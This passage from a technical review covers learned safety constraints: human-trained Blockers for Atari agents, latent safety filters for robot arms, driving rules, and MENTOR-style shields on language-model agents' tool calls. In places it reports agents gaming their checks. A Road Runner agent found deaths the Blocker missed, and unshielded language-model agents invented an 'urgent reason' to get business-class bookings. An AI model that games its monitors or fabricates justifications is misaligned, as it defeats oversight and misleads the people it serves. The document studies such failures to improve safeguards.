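In *Road Runner*, the method reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate them. An agent in this game can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1, so training rewards any kind of death that the Blocker fails to recognise. An early Blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained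 Blocker let through a twentieth as many deaths.

Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, the main reason was forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer gets penalties for entering it, so further training can overwrite what it learned. Even an agent that had mastered the game attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze its network and made it always choose its top-rated action. The Blocker therefore has to stay on after training, like the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues.

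Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost in human time as

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For *Pong*, the human labelling time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. Catastrophes were this frequent because an untrained agent often makes the forbidden move. Once the agent has learned to avoid it, there are about 100,000 observations per attempted catastrophe, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from, and watching them would take a person at least a year. Collecting examples therefore takes longer as the agent becomes more careful. One proposed remedy is to use agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes early on.

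The experiments also included only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. But in *Pong*, the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost, so preventing the loss takes lookahead, as with the braking car.

### From visible failures to unavoidable ones

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, leave this lookahead to a program. Their latent safety filter works as follows:

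1. Train a world model on recorded camera images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state *z*, which is a long list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. Label the frames in which a failure, such as a spill, is visible.
3. Train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures.
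4. Compute a value V(z), which measures how close the robot will come to failure from *z* even if it does everything it can to avoid it.
5. At run time, predict the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If its V is above a threshold, let the action through. Otherwise, replace it with the action that leads to the highest V.

The fourth step uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for computing unsafe sets. In its basic form, V satisfies

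V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state after the action. The maximum means that the robot picks the best action available. The minimum keeps the worse of the present and the future, so a single failure along the way is enough to make V negative. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so later success could make up for a spill. The unsafe set consists of all states where V is negative.

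Suppose a robot is lifting an open bag of sweets, and ℓ is 1 while the sweets are in the bag and −1 once they are on the table. Just after a sharp pull, the sweets are still in the bag but will fall out at the next step whatever the robot does. Here ℓ is 1 and the best next value is −1, so V is −1. One step earlier, the robot could still pull gently, so V was 1.

This basic equation also has wrong solutions. In the example, setting V to −1 everywhere satisfies it too, and a filter with that solution would block every action. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a version with only one solution:

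V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so each value also includes a small share of the current classifier output. If the world model's predictions are random, V(z′) is an average over them.

Discounting makes distant failures count for less. With γ = 0.9, the state one step before an unavoidable spill has a value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Seven steps before the spill, the value is slightly above zero, so a filter with a threshold of zero would miss the danger. At 15 steps per second, the filter would give less than half a second of warning. With γ = 0.9999, the value does not rise above zero until the spill is almost 7,000 steps away.

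A latent state has too many dimensions to calculate V exactly, so reinforcement learning approximates it, together with a policy that avoids failure. This training takes place inside the world model, so it requires no more real spills. In the simplest test, each simulated run started from a recorded image and lasted at most 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. This method needs recordings of failures but no expert, whereas constraint learning can recover an unsafe set from safe demonstrations.

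### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In the first test, a simulated car drove at a constant 1 m/s and could only steer. The filter received images and the car's heading, and had to keep the car away from a round obstacle. Compared with the exact solution, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable, the filter's policy avoided a crash in 240 cases, and a policy trained on the car's true position and dynamics did so in 246. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter also classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash.

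In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one example run, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen. The table compares the latent safety filter with SQRL, a filter that estimates the risk of failure and rejects actions above a risk limit. Each row covers 50 runs.

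| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person picked up the bag safely, and 150 in which the sweets spilled. To get a policy that would reliably spill sweets, the researchers trained it on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, it spilled a single Skittle. A policy trained on careful demonstrations lost only one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

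The filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control. It blocked sharp upward pulls and slowed sideways swings. It prevented spills from Skittles bags in other colours, but not from two of the three kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder treated the bags as similar, while the world model's predictions were wrong for the stiffer material.

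*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to a walking humanoid robot that must avoid obstacles. But switching abruptly between the task policy and the safety policy can disrupt a task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a filter built on a safe-or-failed classifier is poorly suited to smaller corrections because its values jump suddenly, as from 1 to −1 in the bag example.

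### States the data doesn't cover

A world model can make absurd predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car's training data included no runs that entered one of two forbidden zones. When the car drove into that zone in simulation, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such a prediction will approve the action.

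Their solution is to treat unfamiliar transitions as failures. Several networks, five in the robot-arm tests, learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. They tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. The program measures this disagreement, *u*, after subtracting the random variation that the networks themselves predict. It then replaces ℓ(z) in the recursive equation with

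min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is the largest disagreement allowed. If *u* exceeds ε, the result is negative, just as it is for a visible failure. The recursive equation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar states before it reaches them. If even the safety policy's action would lead to too much disagreement, the robot can stop and wait for a person.

The program sets ε using recorded runs that were kept out of training. In the simulations, it set ε so that at least 95% of new runs of the same kind would exceed ε in no more than 5% of their steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but does not limit how many dangerous situations the filter will miss.

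In one simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent safety filter, and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. A filter using a simpler measure of disagreement that did not separate out random variation reduced failures to 18%, but it left 28% of runs unfinished, and fewer runs succeeded than with no filter.

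The difference was much larger on a real robot playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 82% of replays with the original filter and in 8% with the new one.

The new filter's advantage over the original depends on how much data is missing. In the car simulation, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 careful expert runs with different numbers of random ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe states equal weight. The new filter scored 0.93 and the original 0.84 with 50 random runs, but both scored 0.97 with 500.

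### Predictions that are confidently wrong

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that sped up by 50% in a slippery zone. The zone was missing from the training data, but the networks' disagreement hardly changed when the car entered it, and the car crashed into an obstacle.

They also tested the method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which adjusts the filter's threshold when its estimates of V are inconsistent from one step to the next. This failed too, because the estimates all depended on the same wrong world model and so could be consistent without being correct.

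Cao and Bansal instead measure the prediction error directly. After each action, their program encodes the new camera image as a latent state and calculates its distance from the predicted one. It then considers every latent state within some radius of its next prediction, and decides whether to intervene based on the lowest V among them. The radius grows with recent prediction error, so the filter behaves almost normally when predictions have been accurate and intervenes earlier when they have been poor.

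The radius is a quantile of past errors, and the program keeps adjusting which quantile it uses. In the robot-arm tests, the program aimed for the error to exceed the radius in 20% of steps. Whenever it did, the program lowered the share of past errors it would leave outside the radius by 4 percentage points, which generally makes the radius larger, and after every other step it raised that share by 1 point. These adjustments balance out when one error in five exceeds the radius. The radius also has an upper limit, because a very large one would include latent states that don't correspond to anything physical.

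They tested different filters on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded throws in 480 runs. Half of the recorded throws had missed the bin. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of these failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the original latent safety filter and the one with the adjustable threshold were mostly ineffective, but the filter of Seo and colleagues and the new filter still worked. When camera images were delayed by ten frames, or two-thirds of a second, even the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

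Replays can't show whether a filter makes a robot get stuck. In a simulation where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures when the world model didn't match the conditions. But it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The new filter failed more often but had the highest success rate.

The correction increases computing time from about 18 ms to 40 ms per step, which is still fast enough for 15 steps per second. It also depends on errors that have already occurred, so it may come too late for a sudden change. The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. With the settings from the tomato test, the error could exceed the radius in up to 45% of steps even in a very long run, and this bound holds with a probability of only 75%.

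### Information missing from the latent state

None of these corrections helps if the latent state doesn't contain the information that matters. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot the task of holding a pan of wax over a hotplate and lifting it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also used an infrared camera succeeded every time.

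This weakness is easy to miss in the usual accuracy figures. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's images labelled 87% of frames correctly, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%. With the infrared images, both figures were at least 97%.

Sometimes a camera can detect a failure but not predict it. In another test, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. When the bottle was full and the robot had only a camera, the world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. When the gripper also had a touch sensor, this happened only once. Kim and colleagues found that training a filter with the extra sensor can improve it even if it later has only the camera, although it also becomes more cautious.

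Caution of this kind can also come from the encoder, even when the images contain everything the filter needs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure it by grouping recorded transitions into cells with similar latent states and actions. If a cell contains 40 safe transitions and one collision, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block all 41 to block the collision. Mootz and colleagues prove that if such a filter blocks every unsafe transition in the data, it must also block at least a share of the safe ones equal to the overlap, which is the share of all safe transitions that lie in cells with at least one unsafe transition.

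The test used a simulated maze where a program pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands in a random place and is visible only in the camera images. If the filter refuses a push, the ball brakes. The test compared three sources for the filter's latent state: an ordinary world model, a world model that also learned to predict safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each filter was then calibrated to let through about 2% of unsafe actions.

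| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of all runs ended with it touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters reduced wall contacts further, to 1% or less, but often stopped the ball before it made much progress.

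To find out why, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter based on the ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. Its encoder had received images of the block but discarded the information. When safety labels were added to the world model's training, the filter distinguished the two scenes in only 10% of the pairs, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86%.

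The ordinary filter still met its overall limit of 2%, because most unsafe actions involved walls and it could detect those. A filter can therefore meet an average limit and still miss many failures of one kind. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder, so it is more useful for comparing encoders than on its own. The results come from a single maze.

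### A different constraint after training

The filters described so far use a fixed definition of failure. If a table-sweeping robot has learned to keep objects out of the left corner and the user now wants the right corner clear, someone has to label new failures and train a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the constraint by providing a picture of the unwanted outcome, such as chocolates in the right corner.

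Their filter replaces the failure classifier with a measure of how similar the current latent state is to the one in the picture. During training, the program picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as a possible constraint, so the learned value depends on both the current state and the picture. A state counts as a failure if its similarity passes a threshold. The program sets this threshold using pairs of images that people consider similar, so that the filter recognises a chosen share of the pairs as similar, such as 90%. Choosing 99% makes the robot keep a greater distance.

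Raw latent states are a poor basis for this comparison, so a small additional network learns which differences matter for safety. In a car simulation with 50 different constraints, the filter classified 8% of unsafe states as safe with this network and 48% without it. From safe starting states, its policy avoided failure 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a latent safety filter trained for one fixed constraint. The filter still needs the full latent states to calculate V. When Agrawal and colleagues gave it only the additional network's reduced versions, its success rate dropped to 50.4%, because that network had kept the car's position but discarded its heading.

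A real robot replayed 30 sweeping movements that pushed objects towards a forbidden region. With the new filter, the objects were too close to that region in less than 2% of the recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained for a different region, did worse because many of the requested regions matched none of the three. When the forbidden region lay between two of the trained ones, none of the fixed filters detected the danger.

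The method works only for constraint images like those in the training data, and the additional network needs detailed labels, here the positions of the objects in 300 runs. A single image can show an outcome, such as chocolates in the wrong corner, but not a rule such as "don't sweep fast near the edge". *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores filters that take the constraint in words instead.

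## Why learn rules about actions, and not only about events?

To train a latent safety filter, people label events such as a spill or a toppled block, and a program works out which movements to prevent. "No spills" and "no collision" are event rules, which define what counts as failure, whatever caused it. An action rule forbids a particular choice in a particular situation, such as "don't hold your speed at 20 m/s when the gap is below 50 m". A shield can only intervene on actions, so enforcing an event rule means deriving action rules from it, which requires predicting what each action will lead to.

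Philosophers make a similar distinction. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on rules that govern other rules, separates statements about what ought to be from statements about what ought to be done. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) reviews a reduction that logicians use to connect the two. The reduction adds a proposition meaning "a violation has occurred" and treats an action as forbidden if it would lead to a violation. This is easy to write down, but working out what an action would lead to is hard.

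### Half a second too late

If the car that drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² makes one decision every half second, holding its speed for one more step uses up 10 m.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Brake now | Hold speed for one step, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | stops with 20 m left | stops with 10 m left |
| 45 m | stops with 5 m left | hits the obstacle at 7 m/s |
| 35 m | hits the obstacle at 7 m/s | hits the obstacle at 12 m/s |

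At 45 m the car is still in a safe state, because it needs only 40 m to stop. A monitor that checks only the current state would not flag it. But if the car holds its speed, the gap shrinks to 35 m and a crash is unavoidable. To prevent this, a rule has to mention the car's action as well as its state, so that it can forbid holding speed at 45 m.

Labeling the event doesn't identify which action was the mistake. The crash comes about three seconds after the decision to hold speed. In between, the car decides to brake six times, and each time braking is the best action available. A program that treated the last action before every crash as the mistake would learn to forbid braking.

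One solution is to learn a score for each combination of state and action. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced SQRL, which Nakamura and colleagues later compared with their own filter. SQRL's "safety critic" estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes a given action now. People or sensors label only the failures. Training then passes these labels back to earlier steps by making each step's estimate depend on the next step's, multiplied by a discount factor.

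If the step that ends in the crash scores 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, holding speed at 45 m scores 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The six braking decisions score even higher, but so does every other action available at those gaps. At 45 m, braking scores zero, and this difference between two actions in the same state shows that holding speed was the mistake. The critic needs examples of both safe and unsafe choices to learn this difference, so SQRL has to explore some unsafe ones in a preliminary training phase.

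*FAITH* (2026) makes the same point about values that depend only on the state. Such a value can identify the states from which safety is still possible, but it can't rank actions without a model of the dynamics. A critic that also takes the action as input doesn't need a separate model at run time, because it learns the relevant predictions during training. These predictions can be wrong, and *FAITH* describes its scores as practical estimates, not a formal certificate.

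Both actions in the last row of the table lead to a crash, so the rule "no collision" leaves the car with no permitted action. The filter in *FAITH* chooses the less harmful action in such cases. Here, it would have the car hit the obstacle at 7 m/s instead of 12.

### Doing the prediction in advance

An engineer can also derive the action rule with algebra. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, did this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition on current measurements paired with a response that is guaranteed to avoid a collision if it begins while the condition holds. The condition depends only on the present, although its purpose is to keep the car safe in the future.

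For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, the condition is

gap > vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b,

where v is the speed, ρ the longest possible response time, a the acceleration the car might still apply during that time, and b its braking rate. With a response time of 0.5 s and no acceleration, the right-hand side is 10 + 0 + 40 = 50 m. The car must therefore brake at 45 m. If it might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it responds, the threshold rises to about 54 m. When the obstacle is a moving car, the formula subtracts the distance that car would cover in an emergency stop.

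Hasuo gives a proof that the rule prevents a collision as long as other road users behave within certain limits. It doesn't cover, for example, a car in front that stops instantly because a comet has hit it. At run time, the car only has to compare two numbers, because a person already worked out the prediction when writing the proof.

### Does an action rule make prediction unnecessary?

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) argue in *Safety Through Permissibility* that action rules have a practical advantage over rules about states. A shield that protects a set of safe states needs a model to predict where each action will lead. If a user instead lists the forbidden actions for each situation, the shield only has to look up the proposed action. They also find "unsafe" a more intuitive description of actions than of states, which they would rather call "dangerous".

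Their rules are short. In a simulation where a cart balances a pole, an episode fails if the pole leans more than 12°. Once the lean exceeds 3° and is increasing, the shield forbids pushing the cart away from the side the pole is tipping towards. In a driving simulation, a car more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge must not steer further outwards.

The lookup avoids prediction at run time, but someone had to choose 3° and "halfway", and good choices depend on what will happen next. A threshold of 11° would make the lookup just as quick, but by then it might be too late to keep the pole from falling. A list that forbids the car from holding its speed at distances below 40 m still permits the mistake at 45 m, even though the list looks reasonable to anyone who knows the car's stopping distance. A list of forbidden actions is in effect a handwritten version of the model that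 the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues require.

Politowicz and colleagues' claim that their shields guarantee safety holds only if the list contains every unsafe action. They deliberately left their lists incomplete, because the agent is supposed to learn the other unsafe actions from the low rewards it gets when it fails. They also concede that a shield guarantees safety for only one step, and give the example of a vehicle that turns too late to overcome its momentum. Their analysis covers only deterministic environments.

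The experiments by Politowicz and colleagues show why someone might prefer a written list to a poor model. The pole-balancing agent learned an optimal policy in 200 episodes with the list, while an agent without a shield had not learned one after 500. In the driving task, a shield that simulated future trajectories kept approving actions at the edge of the road because its simulations found safe states. A shield built with the method of Alshiekh and colleagues kept the car on the road, but the car drifted close to the edge. That shield credited rewards to the action the agent had proposed rather than the one it carried out, which Politowicz and colleagues think slowed learning. Their comparison therefore tests more than the choice between states and actions.

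### From a company manual to a verdict on each tool call

Action rules suit language-model agents because a tool call is a discrete choice that a program can inspect before it takes effect. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from a manual written for human staff. In its example, a business-travel manual requires a distance check before any booking, bans flights under 500 km, and permits business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

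MENTOR processes the manual once and then uses the result for every task:

1. One language model translates the manual into temporal logic and into constraints on the arguments of tool calls. Another writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the verdicts of the formulas and sends disagreements back for revision, and a third model settles any that remain.
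2. A program turns the temporal formulas into a game, much like the one for the hot-water tank. The agent chooses a tool, and the environment chooses the result.
3. The program solves the game and marks the unsafe tools in each position, meaning those that violate a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the tools that bring the agent closer to completing an outstanding duty, such as making the requested booking.
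4. During a task, the shield looks up each proposed tool in the current position. A constraint solver checks the arguments and can suggest permitted ones.

Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. If the agent tries to book right away, the shield blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. The check returns 700 km, so a flight is allowed. The agent then tries to book business class, but the user gave no urgent reason, so the shield blocks that too and suggests economy. It also blocks the agent from ending the task before a booking has succeeded, but drops this requirement after a set number of calls.

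The formulas cover both actions and events. "The agent calls the flight-booking tool" depends only on the proposed call and the history, so the shield can evaluate it before the call runs. "The booking succeeded" depends on the result of the call. The game connects the two by including every result that the environment might return.

The game needs to predict much less here than a shield for a car does, because the manual's author has already translated the company's aims into instructions about particular actions. The program only has to work out how those instructions interact. MENTOR doesn't learn rules from behaviour either. Its specification is hand-written in the sense used so far, with a language model doing the translation.

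Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task in compliance with the manual in all five attempts. They delivered the shield's decisions either only as text in the tool's reply, or by also changing the probabilities of the agent's next words so that it could not write an unsafe tool name. The table gives the results on two domains of AgentOrca, a benchmark for following procedures.

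| Agent | Bank: no shield | Bank: text | Bank: text and probabilities | Healthcare: no shield | Healthcare: text | Healthcare: text and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0% | 76% | 43% | 0% | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 37% | 80% | 63% | 23% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 82% | 90% | 84% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 33% | 80% | 67% | 15% | 82% | 74% |

On MANTRA, a harder benchmark from the same group, the gains were smaller. Across its four domains, GPT-5.4 mini complied in 21% to 62% of tasks without a shield and in 40% to 77% with the text version of the shield. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by 3 to 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 often ignored the text, but its compliance rose from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% when the shield also changed the model's word probabilities. In company IT operations, Gemma 4 with a shield complied in 72% of tasks, more than either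 proprietary model did without one.

The suggestions appear to matter as much as the blocking. When agents without a shield learned that business class required an urgent reason, they often made one up. AgentSpec, which blocks calls according to fixed rules, stopped the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs on one such task. But it didn't suggest economy, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, blocked 50 calls in a row in another task because it misread the manual.

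MENTOR also relies on one language model to translate the manual and another to label, at run time, the user's request and any tool results written in ordinary language. Using a weaker model for translation can sharply reduce compliance. For Llama 3.1 in the operations domain, the share of tasks completed three times out of three fell from 38% to 11%. In one domain, replacing GPT-4.1 with an open-weight model not trained for labelling reduced Qwen3's score from 80% to 7% or less. A small model trained for labelling did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini. Even when the labels are correct, agreement between the formulas and the test traces is evidence, but not proof, that the translation is right.

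Another result from Anand and colleagues is a good argument for checking actions as well as outcomes. In one task of SOP-Bench, another benchmark, an agent looks up a patient's details and then passes them to a registration tool. The simulated tool returned the correct stored answer regardless of its inputs, and the scoring program checked only that answer. As a result, 68% of the "successful" runs by unshielded Qwen3 contained a registration call that contradicted the earlier lookups. With the text version of the shield, none did. An event rule that checked only the final answer would have missed all of these errors, and a real registration system might not have corrected them.

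### Learning action rules from failed runs

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) infers action rules from an agent's own successes and failures. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, some tasks end immediately if the agent "focuses" on the object under test before focusing on the thermometer. A language model can infer the right order from failed runs, but the agent broke this rule in 70% of episodes whether or not the prompt stated it.

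MetaAct turns such a lesson into a guard that removes the action from the agent's options until its condition is met. The language model doesn't write code. It picks one of six templates and fills in the details:

- do one kind of action before another
- don't repeat an action that changed nothing
- don't redo something already done
- don't go back to a place already visited
- replace a vague reference, such as "the substance", with the object the goal implies
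- act only on objects relevant to the goal.

A program then replays old traces to see which steps the guard would have blocked. The guard has to block at least one step in 30% of the failed runs. It may block no more than 10% of the steps in successful runs and no more than 15% of useful steps, meaning those that changed something in successful or high-scoring runs. If the guard fails this check, the language model receives the counterexamples and tries again, for up to three rounds. The successful runs are essential, because in an early test on WebShop, a shopping simulation, a guard inferred from failures alone interfered with 61.4% of successful runs.

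With the guards in place, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 70% to zero in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop. But Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same guards that blocked actions, so a figure near zero was almost inevitable and doesn't show that the rules were right. The task scores are better evidence, because the guards aren't used to calculate them. The scores rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop, and over three repetitions the average scores were within a point of those with hand-written rules.

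These rules target task failure, not harm. The failures are experiments and purchases that the simulated agent got wrong, and none of the six templates mentions damage to people, property or data. In the results, "harmful" describes a guard that blocks useful actions. The method could learn rules about harm only if someone labelled harmful runs as failures. Without such labels, a shopping agent that buys the right product but leaks the customer's address counts as successful. If such runs were common, the replay test would reject a guard against leaks because it would interfere with runs labelled successful.

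The replay test also doesn't distinguish causes from symptoms. Suppose every crash in a log began with the car holding its speed at a gap of 45 m and braking only at 35 m. The rule "never brake at 20 m/s when the gap is 35 m" would pass the test if it blocked a step in every crash and none in any safe run, even though enforcing it would make every crash worse.

Finding a rule that fires at all was also difficult. In one analysis, the program accepted guards for only 10 of 30 types of ScienceWorld task. Across five sets of attempts, 71% of rejected guards blocked nothing in the failed runs. Neither an additional template nor a more lenient test helped much. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a description of what went wrong into a rule that blocks the relevant step.

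### What action rules cost

A person can often label an event at a glance, but has to investigate to label the action responsible for it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the wrong answer appeared at step 19. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Applying this definition requires predicting how the rest of the run would have gone after the correction.

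Their program reconstructs how each step used the results of earlier ones. On 184 failed runs with human annotations, it found the exact step where the mistake occurred 52.7% of the time with the best of three language models. On 300 runs from a benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, it reached 80.3%. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, tried to find the mistake using runs labelled only as failures, apart from a small set with step labels for tuning. Their accuracy with one small model ranged from 23% to 62% across five datasets. Later steps often look worse than the mistake, since one plausible but wrong argument can cause many error messages and retries. If half the labels point to the wrong step, rules learned from them will forbid many harmless actions.

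Direct human intervention, as with the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues, labels actions without anyone having to work out afterwards which one was the mistake, but only if the person recognises the mistake in time. An observer who waits until the gap looks alarming may not step in until it has shrunk to 35 m.

An action rule is also right only for a particular system. "No collision" applies equally to a lorry and a bicycle, but "brake below 50 m" is right only for one speed, braking rate and response time. On the wet road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s², the threshold is 60 m. Because limits on braking and acceleration vary with weather, road surface, vehicle and driving style, *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of road users, estimates them from recorded trajectories. A person still writes the form of the rule, and the program fills in the numbers. Ordinary driving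 records are an imperfect source for these numbers because drivers rarely brake as hard as their cars allow.

The most serious safety weakness of action rules is that many different actions can cause the same event. A rule about braking doesn't stop the car from swerving into another lane and hitting something there. Similarly, the rule against the delete command doesn't prevent data loss by other means, and every new tool may add another way to lose data. An event rule covers all of these actions from the start, if something can predict or at least detect the event.

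### Using both

The usual way to combine the two is to keep the event rule as the specification and have a program derive the action rules from it. The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this for small simulated worlds. It uses a model and a safety property to compute the risk of each action in each state, then gives the agent a list of the actions whose risk is low enough. In a test where an agent could slip into lava, shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% allowed only a few violations, while an unshielded agent kept committing them throughout training. If the floor became more slippery, an engineer could update the model and recompute the list without changing the rule about lava.

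No comparable model exists for most of the software that language-model agents use, so researchers train or prompt a model to predict the consequences of actions. *SafePred* (2026) looks for risks in the behavior of computer-operating agents by making separate short-term and long-term predictions. Asking a large language model to look ahead before every action takes a lot of computation, so *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a small recurrent network that updates a compact summary of the risk as the run proceeds.

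Good predictions improve safety only if they change what the agent does. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that receive no predictions, agents that may use them as advice, and agents whose actions a guardrail restricts using them. Integrating the predictions more tightly did not by itself make the agents safer or more effective. Even when the predictions for individual actions had proved reliable, violations occurred later in the run. For example, a program that looks only one step ahead can correctly predict that holding speed when the gap is 45 m will leave a gap of 35 m and no collision, and so approve the action.

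Hand-written action rules can cover some of the cases where prediction is weak. An engineer could forbid the delete command for certain folders and use an event rule, "no unrecoverable loss of data", to judge every other call. The action rule works even if the world model fails, while the event rule also covers commands the engineer didn't think of. If data is lost despite both, the log contains an action that neither the action rule nor the predictions caught, and someone can investigate which call was responsible.

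## How does a planner use a learned constraint?

A shield checks one proposed action at a time, while a planner compares whole sequences of actions before the system takes the first one. An engineer has to decide where in that comparison to apply the constraint. The choice matters most when the learned constraint is wrong, or so strict that no plan satisfies it.

### Deleting forbidden branches

Many planners search a tree in which each branch is an action and each node is the predicted state after it. The simplest method is to check each branch before exploring it, delete it if the constraint forbids that action in that state, and search the remaining branches for the best path. As with the braking car, the constraint can mark only the failure set if the search looks far enough ahead. Deleting branches also saves time. Three possible actions at each of ten steps give 59,049 sequences, and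 deleting one action at the first step removes 19,683 of them.

When a learned constraint deletes a branch from the search tree, the planner cannot choose that branch, however well it scores on the planner's objective. Engineers need this when the constraint is correct, but a false alarm may delete the best route or the only one. If no path to the goal remains, the planner can establish this in a finite tree, and the system then needs a default, such as stopping and asking a person. When the constraint misses an unsafe branch, the planner has no such signal, because the branch stays in the tree and looks like any other.

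### Hard constraints and penalties

A robot arm moves continuously, so there is no finite list of branches to delete. Trajectory optimisation instead adjusts all the states and controls of a plan together:

minimise cost(plan) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 at every step,

where x is the state and g is positive in forbidden states. Further conditions make the plan obey the dynamics and the control limits. For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², g is the speed squared over ten, minus the gap.

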